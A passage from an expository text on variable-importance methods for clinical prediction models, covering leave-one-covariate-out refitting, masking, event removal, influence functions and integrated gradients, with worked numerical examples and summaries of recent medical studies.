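LOCO estimates what a predictor adds to all the others. With unlimited data and a perfect learning method, it would equal the gap between the best possible predictions with and without the predictor. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, write this target for the squared loss as

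$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]$$

Here $\mu(X)$ is the average outcome of patients with the same value of every predictor, and $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})$ is the average outcome of patients with the same value of every predictor except $j$. An estimate can be negative even though the target can't, for instance when a useless predictor only added noise to the training. Verdinelli and Wasserman also warn that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for scores near zero, because the estimate's distribution changes shape there. They widen the interval by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. This matters because the lower part of a ranking often consists of scores near zero.

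The main drawback of LOCO is that it requires retraining the model once per predictor. PatientTPP has 65 predictors, so a full LOCO ranking would require 65 further training runs on up to 426,039 patient histories. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights also differ a little, so the analyst may not be able to distinguish a small LOCO score from this variation without training each version several times.

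*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes one substitute that takes less computation. It trains many small models, each on a random subset of the patients and predictors, and averages their predictions. To leave out predictor $j$, the analyst averages only the small models trained without it. If each model gets a random fifth of the predictors, four-fifths of the models can be used. The method avoids refitting, but the scores describe the averaged ensemble, which may not be the model the analyst wants to explain.

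Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, use a single neural network and treat the reduced network as the full one with slightly shifted weights. For small shifts, the output changes almost in proportion to the shift, so a penalised logistic regression can find the best shift with less computation than retraining the network.

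### Masking without refitting

To mask a predictor, the analyst keeps the trained model unchanged and gives every patient the same neutral value for that predictor, often its mean. The three-predictor model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$ shows how much masking differs from refitting.

The mean of $X_1$ is 0, so with $X_1$ masked the model predicts $x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$. Its error, which was the noise $\varepsilon$, becomes $\varepsilon + X_1$. These two terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the average loss rises from 1.00 to 2.00, and the score for $X_1$ is 1.00. In general, the score for a predictor $X_j$ with weight $w$ is $w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which gives 1.00 for $X_2$ and 0.6² = 0.36 for $X_3$. All three scores are half the corresponding permutation scores.

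Now train the model again without $X_1$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, so the best linear guess of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $0.9\,X_2$. A new regression therefore raises the weight of $X_2$ from 1 to 1.9:

$$f_{-1}(x) = 1.9\,x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$$

Its error is $\varepsilon + X_1 - 0.9\,X_2$. The variance of the part after $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1 - 0.9\,X_2) = 1 - 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

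The loss is 1.19, and $X_1$ scores 0.19, as does $X_2$ by symmetry. Neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ carries any information about $X_3$, so leaving out $X_3$ doesn't change their weights, the error is $\varepsilon + 0.6\,X_3$, and the score is again 0.36. Verdinelli and Wasserman give the general rule that, in a linear model, a predictor's score is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other predictors cannot explain.

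| Left out | Rise in loss, masked to the mean | Rise in loss, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| $X_2$ | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| $X_3$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 3.80 | 3.80 |

Masking ranks $X_3$ last, whereas refitting ranks it first. The last row removes both correlated predictors together, which Burk and colleagues call leave-one-group-out. Nothing left in the model can substitute for the pair, so the two methods agree, and the pair's refitting score is ten times the sum of their separate refitting scores. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how refitting differs in general from permuting a predictor in an unchanged model, but does not argue for preferring either method.

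I would be wrong to call one of the two columns a mistake, since they answer different questions.

A hospital that wants to stop collecting a measurement would have to build a new model without it, so the refitting score is the relevant one. An auditor who wants to know which predictors a model already in use depends on should mask each predictor in turn without refitting the model.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) masked predictors on a larger scale in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict 162 diagnoses over the following two years. They had rescaled each of the 39 laboratory measures to an average of 0. On 390 held-out patients, they set one measure at a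 time to 0 at every time step, along with the flag marking whether its values are valid, and recorded the change in AUROC.

Masking glucose lowered the AUROC for type 2 diabetes by 0.036, from 0.65. For kidney disease, the largest drops, 0.043 and 0.039, came from masking two versions of the same estimate of kidney function, one at a time. The other version was still available each time, which suggests that the transformer uses both. A model refitted without one of them would probably lose much less. The largest drop overall, 0.046, came from masking the red blood cell count when predicting myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone-marrow disorders, but the test data had only 21 cases.

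A masked input can also disturb a model simply because it is unusual. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) controls for this. Its model writes out its reasoning and cites items from the patient's record. The researchers masked the cited items, and separately masked the same number of uncited items. Masking the cited items had only a 0.017 larger effect on which findings the model cited than masking the uncited items (95% interval 0.007 to 0.028). Without the control, the researchers could not have separated this small effect from the disturbance that any masking causes.

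### Twelve variables after cardiac arrest

In *Identifying important clinical features for post-cardiac arrest neurological prognostication using clinical BERT*, Kasturi, Proctor and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that predicts how well the brain recovers after a cardiac arrest. The classifier used 12 variables and was based on ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text. They removed the variables one at a time, measured how much performance fell each time, and converted the falls into scores with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

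Neuron-specific enolase, an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release into the blood, had the highest score when measured at 48 hours. The initial heart rhythm was second, and the time until the heart was beating on its own again was third. Kasturi and colleagues attribute about 75% of the total predictive capacity to these three variables, and very little to age and gender.

The order is medically plausible, but the 75% should be interpreted cautiously. Scores from removing one variable at a time rarely add up to a model's whole performance. In the three-predictor model, the refitting scores sum to 0.74, while the predictors together lower the loss by 4.16. The sigmoid also compresses large differences, so a different conversion would give a different percentage. The low scores for age and gender mean that the classifier did about as well when either was removed. Age could still affect recovery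 through variables that remained in the model. The top predictor isn't available until two days after the arrest, which limits its use for the early forecasts that motivated the study.

### A simulation with known importance

The true importance of those 12 variables is unknown, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, used artificial data for which they could calculate it. They wanted to know whether tabular foundation models recover it as well as older methods do. These models are networks pretrained to make predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, which Zhang and colleagues used for neonatal jaundice. Such a network takes the training patients as part of its input and predicts without changing its weights. "Refitting" it without a predictor just means deleting that column from the input, although each deletion still requires a new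 pass over the whole table.

The 48 simulated scenarios varied in the number of observations (200 or 1,000), the number of predictors (10 or 50), and the correlation within pairs of related predictors (0, 0.5 or 0.9). Depending on the scenario, the outcome was related to the predictors linearly, with thresholds, through curves, or only through products of two predictors. Some predictors were irrelevant. Others were proxies, which had no effect of their own but could be correlated with a predictor that did. The correct LOCO score for a proxy is zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated each scenario 50 times and compared two foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three methods based on boosted decision trees, and the elastic net, a penalised linear regression.

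LOCO's accuracy here is the share of truly relevant predictors among its top-ranked ones, counting as many top-ranked predictors as there are relevant ones. For the foundation models and the boosted trees, this share was about 94% to 99% with linear and threshold outcomes and 79% to 83% when only products of predictors mattered. For the elastic net, it was 52% with curved outcomes and 37% with products. LOCO can only detect information that the refitted model can use, and a linear model like the elastic net cannot use a product of two predictors, so removing one of them barely changes its loss.

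The foundation models ranked the predictors more accurately than the boosted trees. Their rank correlation with the true LOCO targets, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.81 to 0.82 for curved outcomes, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for the boosted trees. For products, it was 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.71. An exception was the scenario with products, 1,000 observations, 50 predictors and a correlation of 0.9, where the foundation models identified 67% and 57% of the predictors with a nonzero target and the boosted trees averaged 75%.

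Part of the foundation models' lead may come from the set-up. To save computing time, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the tree methods once, with all predictors present, and reused those settings for every refit, even though a smaller set of predictors may need different settings. Anyone who runs LOCO on a large model will face the same choice between retuning and saving time. The study's predictors were also all continuous and normally distributed, with no missing values, unlike hospital data.

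### Removing one event from a record

For a single event, the analyst keeps the trained model and compares its loss on a patient's record $r$ with its loss on the same record without event $i$, written $r_{\setminus i}$:

$$s_i = L\big(y, f(r_{\setminus i})\big) - L\big(y, f(r)\big)$$

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to the logs of AI agents, to find which earlier step best accounts for a later action. In a patient record, the sign of an event's score depends on the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 30% risk of diabetes with the latest HbA1c test and 18% without it. If the patient develops diabetes, removing the test raises the log loss from 1.20 to 1.71, so its score is 0.51. If the patient stays healthy, removing the test lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.20, so its score is −0.16.

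Many researchers measure the change in the output instead. For example, *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) reports masking one visit at a time in the records of patients with chronic kidney disease and measuring the change in the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. Masking the visit with the highest attention, the weight that the network gives each visit, moved the log-odds by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.17 for a visit with medium attention and 0.08 for one with low attention. A shift of 0.42 would turn a 20% risk into 28% or 14%, depending on the direction.

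How removing an event changes the input depends on how the model encodes the record. In the formula of Huang and colleagues, each event's vector includes the time to the prediction and the event's place in the sequence. Deleting an event leaves the other events' times unchanged but moves the events after it up one place, so part of the score may come from this shift. Other models use separate tokens for the time gaps between events. If the invented patient's two HbA1c tests are exactly a year apart, with the sleep apnea diagnosis 49 days after the first, deleting the diagnosis leaves gaps of 49 and 316 days side by side. The analyst has to merge them into one gap of 365 days, or the model receives a sequence unlike any in its training data. In models that arrange the record as a grid of times and variables, deleting an event only empties a cell.

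A mask token, which holds the event's place without identifying it, avoids these shifts. But a model trained without mask tokens may respond to the unfamiliar token itself. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare three treatments on intensive-care records: deleting the event, replacing its value with the variable's median in the training data, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest other value of that variable. They prefer the nearest value as the most realistic.

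Deleting an HbA1c test removes both the result and the fact that a doctor ordered the test, while replacing the result with the median removes only the result. Replacing it with the nearest value barely changes the loss for a patient whose readings are stable, even if the model relies heavily on HbA1c. Diagnoses have no median or nearest value, so the choice for them is mostly between deletion and a mask.

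Computing leave-one-out loss changes requires one run of the model on the full record and one more for each event removed. A record with 2,400 events, the average in Huang and colleagues' data, therefore requires 2,401 runs, and 10,000 such records require about 24 million. Removing events in pairs, to detect two tests that can replace each other, would take 2.9 million runs for a single record. The number of runs is the main reason for estimating the effect of removal from gradients, which cover all the events in a record at once.

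### Value and position

Removing an event also doesn't show whether the model used what the event was or when it happened. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It puts a record's events into many random orders, masks random subsets of them, and measures how much each event changes the output at each position. An event's value importance is its average effect over all positions, and its position importance is the slope, or how much the effect rises or falls as the event moves later.

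A toy example from the paper shows that removing items one at a time can miss the effect of their order. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and 0 otherwise, and gloves have value only as a left-right pair. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth 0, and removing any one item leaves it at 0, so every leave-one-out score is 0. OrdShap still credits the hats and the bag, because the hats would have value if they came after the bag.

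Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, with models that predict death or a stay of at least three days. For one patient, reordering the events without changing them often switched the prediction from a short stay to a long one. In that record, a bedside glucose test got a high score from KernelSHAP, a widely used method that averages over many masked versions of the input. OrdShap attributed most of that score to the test's position in the record, with a later test indicating a longer stay. This makes sense for a routine test that reveals little about a patient's condition.

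They also masked the highest-scoring events in 200 test records per model, shuffled the order, and checked how often the prediction stayed the same. A good ranking should make this agreement fall quickly, so lower is better. For length of stay in eICU, the agreement score was 0.573 with OrdShap, 0.618 with leave-one-out scores and 0.821 with random ones. For deaths in MIMIC-III, the scores were 0.472, 0.495 and 0.694. The shuffling favours OrdShap, which is built around reordering, but leave-one-out still came close. OrdShap also takes a lot of computation, because there are far too many possible subsets and orders to try them all and it has to sample them.

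### Removing a training record

Leave-one-out loss changes rank past patients rather than predictors. Computing them exactly would require retraining the model without each patient in turn and measuring the change in the loss on a given prediction, which for PatientTPP's data would mean hundreds of thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate this change from gradients with respect to the model's weights. Roughly, a record is influential if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on the new case. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on language models by removing all sentences with a certain property from the training text, retraining to confirm that the model had learned the property from them, and checking whether influence functions picked out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up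 to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, but for facts the share was at most 35%. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied the gradient similarity that many of these methods use. Different tasks with the same answer format had a similarity of about 0.4, while the same questions in a different type of format had a similarity near zero. Neither study used patient records, but a hospital applying these methods would need to check whether the patients ranked as influential share a disease with the new case or only a style of record-keeping.

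## How gradients credit single events

Influence functions use gradients with respect to a model's weights. To credit the events in one patient's record, an analyst keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the inputs. Software for training neural networks already does this kind of calculation through backpropagation, which runs the network forwards to get the prediction and then backwards to get its rate of change with respect to every input at once. For a record with 2,400 events, one forward and one backward pass replace 2,401 separate runs. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, whereas removing an event is a large change. Gradient-based methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

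### The gradient and gradient times input

The simplest score for a predictor is the gradient of the model's output:

$$G_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

In image recognition, a saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) treats the gradient as a measure of sensitivity rather than a true attribution, because it leaves out the patient's value for the predictor.

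In the three-predictor model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$, the gradients are the weights, 1, 1 and 0.6. They are the same for every patient, including one whose $X_1$ is average and therefore adds nothing to the prediction. A gradient also depends on the unit of measurement. If a hospital records birth weight in grams instead of kilograms, its gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, and birth weight drops down the ranking although every prediction stays the same. In deep networks, the gradient can also change sharply between nearly identical inputs. The SmoothGrad variant reduces these changes by averaging the gradient over copies of the input with a little random noise added.

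Multiplying the gradient by the patient's value removes the dependence on units, because the thousand times smaller gradient now goes with a thousand times larger number:

$$GI_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

For the patient with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$, the scores are 1, 1 and −0.6. They add up to the prediction of 1.4, because this model is a weighted sum with no constant. For other models, gradient times input is a first-order Taylor approximation. It takes the slope at the patient's input and extends it in a straight line back to an input of zero:

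$$f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

The scores therefore add up to roughly $f(x) - f(0)$, but the approximation is poor if $f$ curves between $0$ and $x$. Langbein and colleagues warn that the predictions of survival models, which give the probability of surviving to each point in time, are often too curved for this approximation.

### One score per event

Nobody can take the gradient with respect to a diagnosis code, because there is no such thing as a slightly different code. The analyst uses the event's embedding instead. If event $i$ has the embedding $\mathbf e_i$ with components $e_{id}$, its gradient-times-input score is

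$$A_i = \sum_d e_{id}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{id}}$$

Suppose an event's embedding is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8) and its gradients are (0.3, 0.1, −0.5, 0.2). Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 0.15, −0.10, −0.10 and 0.16, which sum to a score of 0.11. Summing is natural because the effects of small changes in several inputs add up. If all four embedding numbers shrink by 1%, the output falls by about 1% of 0.11.

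Adding up the absolute values of the products would give 0.51, which is hard to interpret. A network could store the same information along rotated axes of the embedding and make identical predictions. The sum of absolute values would then change, while the signed sum would stay the same. For intensive-care records, Yeo and colleagues add up the signed scores over the embedding, then rank the events by the absolute value of that sum.

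Huang and colleagues' formula adds vectors for an event's code, number, time and place in the sequence. The gradient is the same for every vector in such a sum, so the event's score splits exactly into one share for the code, one for the laboratory value and one for the timing. This split isn't available when a network multiplies the event's vector by a function of its date.

### Where the estimate of masking fails

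Masking an event by setting its vector to zero changes the output from $f(r)$ to about $f(r) - A_i$, so gradient times input estimates the effect of masking each event without the extra runs. The same calculation with the gradient of the loss, and with the sign reversed, estimates the leave-one-out loss change:

$$L_{\text{masked}} - L \approx -\,x_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

Suppose a patient in the three-predictor model has $x_1 = 1.5$ and a prediction that is 0.5 too low, so the squared loss is 0.25. Masking $X_1$ to its mean of 0 lowers the prediction by 1.5, which increases the error to 2.0 and raises the loss by 3.75, to 4.00. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x_1$ is −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1. Multiplying it by the change in $x_1$, −1.5, gives an estimated rise of only 1.5. If the prediction were 0.5 too high instead, masking $X_1$ would raise the loss by 0.75, but the estimate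 would be −1.5, which has the wrong sign.

With $\varepsilon$ for the patient's error (the outcome minus the prediction) and $w$ for the predictor's weight, the exact rise is

$$(\varepsilon + w x_j)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 2\,w\,x_j\,\varepsilon + w^2 x_j^2$$

The gradient captures the first term, here 1.5, but not the second, here 2.25. This omission matters less for a single event in a long record, because one event among hundreds usually changes the prediction only a little. If masking an event lowers the prediction by 0.05 and the error is 0.5, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.0025.

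Averaging over patients makes the problem worse. The error has a mean of zero and is unrelated to the predictors, so the first term averages to zero. The second term averages to $w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which is the whole masking score, 1.00 for $X_1$. The average first-order change in loss is therefore zero for all three predictors and cannot rank them. The same is true of any model whose prediction equals the average outcome of patients with the same predictors, because the errors cancel within each group. On the training data of an ordinary least-squares regression the average is exactly zero, because the fitted weights make $\sum x_j\,\varepsilon$ zero for each predictor. With log loss, the same argument applies to the error $y - p$. In practice, any nonzero average comes from chance, overfitting and bad calibration.

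Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the zeros but makes the scores depend on the typical size of the noise. If the predictors and the noise follow normal distributions, the scores become 1.27, 1.27 and 0.76. Doubling the noise would double every score, even with the same model.

Cohort rankings therefore usually use the gradient of the output, which also requires no known outcomes. A normally distributed predictor with variance 1 has an average absolute value of 0.80, so the mean absolute scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.48. Masking gave the same order, with scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.36. But $X_3$ now gets 60% of the score of $X_1$ instead of 36%, because the weight is no longer squared. Averaging the squared attributions would reproduce the masking scores exactly.

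Output gradients can also fail by understating an event's effect when a prediction is close to its limit. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of a disease as $-3 + 4a + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the patient has had two particular events and 0 otherwise. With both events, the log-odds are 5 and the risk is 99.3%. The risk can hardly rise, so the gradient is tiny, and gradient times input credits each event with only 2.7 percentage points. Yet masking either event lowers the risk to 73.1%, a drop of 26.2 points.

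### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this kind of saturation. Instead of using the gradient at the patient's input alone, the analyst picks a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, and averages the gradient over the points on a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

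The scores add up to the whole change in the output, and the proof takes two lines. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, each input $j$ moves at the speed $x_j - x'_j$, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate $\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\partial f/\partial x_j$. Integrating this rate over the path gives

$$\sum_j IG_j(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points along the path. For the patient with two events and a baseline of no events, the log-odds along the path are $-3 + 8\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the gradient of the risk with respect to each event is 0.36, 0.92, 0.79, 0.26 and 0.06. The average is 0.475, close to the exact score of 0.473. The two events' exact scores add up to the rise in risk from 4.7% to 99.3%.

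| Method | Score of each event, as risk | Sum of the two | Score of each event, as log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.027 | 0.053 | 4 |
| Masking one event | 0.262 | 0.524 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.946 | 4 |

Masking measures how the output changes when one event is removed and the other stays, while integrated gradients divide the whole rise between the two events. The last column shows that the methods disagree because the output is expressed as a risk. For the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the events, all three methods give the same values. Analysts who explain a classifier should therefore state which output they used.

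The analyst can also use the sum property to check the calculation, which needs more steps if the scores don't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Fifty steps for each of 10,000 records take 500,000 gradient calculations, while removing events one at a time takes roughly 24 million runs. If scaling all inputs by a factor scales the output by the same factor, the gradient is constant on a line from zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then equal gradient times input, so the analyst can skip the path.

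A weakness of the method is that the points on the path blend the real record with the baseline, so a point might contain, for example, 30% of a diabetes diagnosis. No patient has such a record and none appear in the training data, so the model's gradients at these points may have little to do with how it processes real records.

### Choosing the baseline

Every integrated-gradients score is relative to the baseline, and changing the baseline can change the ranking. With a baseline of 0, the patient with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$ gets scores of 1, 1 and −0.6. With a baseline of −1 for all three predictors, the scores are 2, 2 and 0, so $X_3$ no longer gets any credit. These scores add up to 4.0, the difference between the patient's prediction of 1.4 and the baseline's prediction of −2.6.

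A predictor that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, because the factor $x_j - x'_j$ is zero. In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) rescaled the vital signs of sick children, and an oxygen saturation of 97% became 0. With a zero baseline, oxygen saturation would get a score of zero for a child with a steady 97%, even if this reassuring value were the main reason for a low predicted risk.

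Langbein and colleagues name zero and the mean as the usual baselines, but point out that zero can be a bad choice for medical data because a laboratory value of zero may indicate a particular condition when the analyst meant only "no information". They prefer GradSHAP, which computes integrated gradients against many baselines drawn at random from the data and averages the results. The scores then add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and no single artificial reference patient determines them. The number of gradients grows in proportion to the number of baselines, so 100 baselines with 25 steps each require 2,500 gradients per patient.

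Choosing a baseline for an event means choosing between deleting a test and replacing its result. Yeo and colleagues note that a zero-vector baseline credits an observation for existing at all. They instead keep the vectors for the variable and the time and replace only the value, using the variable's median, so the score measures how much an unusual result contributed. A glucose test with a median result could get a high score against the zero vector, but it gets zero against the median.

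Diagnosis codes have no median, and a vector of zeros may lie far from any embedding the network has processed. Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, use the mean embedding of the validation data (a sample set aside while developing the model) as the baseline, which keeps the blended points on the path closer to typical records. They tested this on models that predict new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and early death in a second dataset, MDC. Removing the events that ranked high with the mean baseline changed the prediction more, and keeping only those events preserved it better.

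Amirahmadi and colleagues also wanted explanations with fewer events in them, since integrated gradients tend to spread some credit over nearly everything in a record. They measured the spread with a quantity called the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm, where $a_{id}$ is the score of component $d$ of event $i$:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_d a_{id}^2}$$

Their method keeps the straight path but changes how the steps are spaced along it, setting $\alpha = t^{\theta}$ and choosing $\theta$ separately for each record to make this quantity small. This reduced the quantity by 9–18%, with almost no change in the two removal tests. The gain needs careful interpretation because an exact integral is the same at any speed along the path. A new schedule can therefore change the scores only through the limited number of steps or by giving some parts of the path extra weight. An analyst who uses the method should check that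 the scores still add up to the change in output.

### From event scores to a ranking of predictors

The methods so far score one event in one record. A ranking of predictors needs one number for each type of event across thousands of records, and the way of combining the scores can matter more than the choice of gradient method. Here are invented scores for three types of events in the same group of patients:

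| Event type | Occurrences | Score of each | Signed total | Absolute total | Absolute mean per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension diagnosis | 5,000 | +0.02 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 |
| HbA1c test | 2,000 | half +0.10, half −0.10 | 0 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Acute pancreatitis | 50 | +0.60 | 30 | 30 | 0.60 |

Each column ranks a different event type first. The signed total shows whether an event type raises or lowers the predicted risk overall, but it understates the effect of HbA1c tests, because high results raise the risk and low ones lower it. With a mean baseline, this kind of cancellation makes the signed average of $w(x_j - x'_j)$ zero for every predictor in the three-predictor model, however large its weight.

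The absolute total shows how much the model uses each event type across the population, but it favors frequent types and adds up noise. An event type with 10,000 occurrences and meaningless scores of ±0.01 would have the same absolute total as the hypertension diagnoses. The mean per occurrence shows how much an event matters when it is present, but a type that occurs only twice can rank first by chance, so it is sensible to require a minimum number of occurrences.

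The order of adding scores and taking absolute values also affects the result. If a patient has two HbA1c tests with scores of +0.10 and −0.10, adding the scores and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking the absolute values first gives 0.20. Adding first suits an analyst who wants to know whether a patient's HbA1c history as a whole changed the prediction.

Splitting a predictor into named ranges reduces the cancellation, because "low" and "high" results become separate event types that each tend to push in one direction. *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) applies this idea by converting intensive-care records into 506 named concepts, such as "severe hyperglycaemia" or "falling glucose", and training a transformer on 57,078 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. It scores each event using gradient times input on features inside the network. A sparse transcoder, a small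 added network that re-expresses a layer's calculation with a few active features at a time, extracts these features. The study then averages the signed scores over 300 test patients.

For predictions of death, severely low levels of the blood protein albumin ranked first, followed by raised liver enzymes and rising bicarbonate. A falling liver enzyme and treatment with long-acting insulin had negative scores. The signs are informative here because each concept's name includes a direction, such as "rising" or "falling". Oded and Shahar caution that the scores describe the fitted model rather than the patients' physiology, and they haven't yet checked whether a model trained from different random starting weights would give the same ranking.

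### Three clinical rankings

Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, corrected for common events in a different way. They trained a transformer on the diagnoses and prescriptions of American veterans, 18,126 with pancreatic cancer and 192,722 without. They removed the last three months of records before each cancer diagnosis so that the model would not rely on late symptoms that any doctor would recognise. The AUROC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.822 on held-out patients.

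They applied integrated gradients to the 1,000 training trajectories with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest. A trajectory is a patient's history up to some point in time. Within each trajectory they marked the top 10% of events by score, which would be 14 events in a history of 140. A code's importance is the number of times it lands in the top 10% divided by the number of times it occurs:

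$$\text{importance}(c) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } c \text{ in the top } 10\%}{\text{all occurrences of } c}$$

If the scores had nothing to do with the codes, every code would get about 0.10, however common it was. The measure also keeps a few records with extreme scores from dominating, because it uses only the order of events within each record. The price is that it ignores how large the scores are, so the top 10% counts equally in a record where the events hardly changed the risk. These were the top five codes of each kind for high-risk patients:

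| Rank | Diagnosis | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypertension | Lisinopril |
| 2 | Diabetes | Simvastatin |
| 3 | Disorders of blood fats and other metabolic disorders | Hydrochlorothiazide |
| 4 | Acute pancreatitis | Aspirin |
| 5 | Chronic ischaemic heart disease | Metformin |

The two columns largely match. Lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide treat high blood pressure, simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and metformin treats diabetes. Zheng and colleagues interpret the medications mainly as markers of these conditions. They also warn that integrated gradients measure a code's influence in the context of the other codes in the record, so a high rank doesn't show the code's effect in isolation. Some lower-ranked entries are hard to interpret, such as the tenth diagnosis entry, which combines glaucoma with congenital malformations of the eye.

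The ranking is also limited because the trajectories came from the training data. Rerunning the attribution on the roughly one million held-out patients would address this. A second limitation is that the trajectories may represent fewer than 1,000 patients at each end, because the researchers sampled several per patient. Limiting each patient to one trajectory would address that.

In *A deep learning model to dynamically predict cancer-associated thromboembolism*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a transformer to predict the risk of blood clots in the veins, a frequent complication of cancer treatment. The model predicted this risk for 80,808 veterans in each of the four quarters after treatment began, using 1,862 types of diagnosis and 18 laboratory tests. Each test result became one of four events (low, normal, high or unknown). The AUROC rose from 0.68 in the first quarter to 0.77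 in the fourth. They computed integrated gradients with respect to the embeddings, summed the scores over the components of each embedding, and combined them over all patient trajectories, separately for each quarter.

Brain cancer, lung cancer and cancer that had spread to the liver were among the most important diagnoses. Low albumin ranked high in the first three quarters and shortness of breath in the fourth. Lung cancer was the most common cancer in the data, which would raise its total score over patients. Brain cancer was not among the common types, so its high rank probably reflects large scores per occurrence. All of these are known risk factors for clots, which is some reassurance that the model isn't relying on a quirk of the records. Only 485 of the 4,873 patients who had a clot in the first year had it in the last quarter, so the change from albumin to shortness of breath is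 based on much less data than the rest of the ranking.

Kapur and colleagues used much denser data, the vital signs of critically ill children recorded every second in ambulances during 1,519 transfers between hospitals around London. Two transformers predicted whether a child's breathing or circulation would deteriorate in the next 15 minutes. On held-out transfers the AUROCs were 0.851 for breathing and 0.792 for circulation. Because a vital sign can raise the predicted risk in one minute and lower it in the next, the researchers took the absolute value of the integrated gradients before combining them over time and patients.

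Blood pressure measured with a cuff ranked first for the breathing model, followed by earlier circulatory deterioration, exhaled carbon dioxide, the diagnosis and earlier respiratory deterioration. Exhaled carbon dioxide, blood pressure, heart rate and earlier deteriorations ranked highest for the circulation model. The ranking also depended on the prediction. Oxygen saturation had more influence when the breathing model predicted deterioration, while the diagnosis and earlier respiratory deterioration had more influence when it predicted stability.

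Blood pressure ranks first in the model of breathing problems, which is surprising because Kapur and colleagues defined these problems mainly by a drop in oxygen saturation. This may be partly because cuff pressure enters the model as three series (systolic, mean and diastolic) and oxygen saturation as one, and absolute scores can't cancel when they are summed. Summing also favours any vital sign with hundreds of readings over a fixed variable such as weight. A comparison of models supports Kapur and colleagues' conclusion that vital signs matter more than baseline information. A breathing model with only vital signs reached an AUROC of 0.846, almost as high as the best model, while a model with only baseline information reached 0.669.

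### Risks that change over time

A survival model predicts a whole curve $S(t \mid x)$, the probability that a patient with predictors $x$ has not yet had the event (death, for instance) at time $t$. Langbein and colleagues apply each gradient method separately at every time point, so a predictor gets a curve of scores instead of one number. For GradSHAP(t), their version of GradSHAP, the score of predictor $j$ at time $t$ is

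$$R_j(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f\big(t \mid x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

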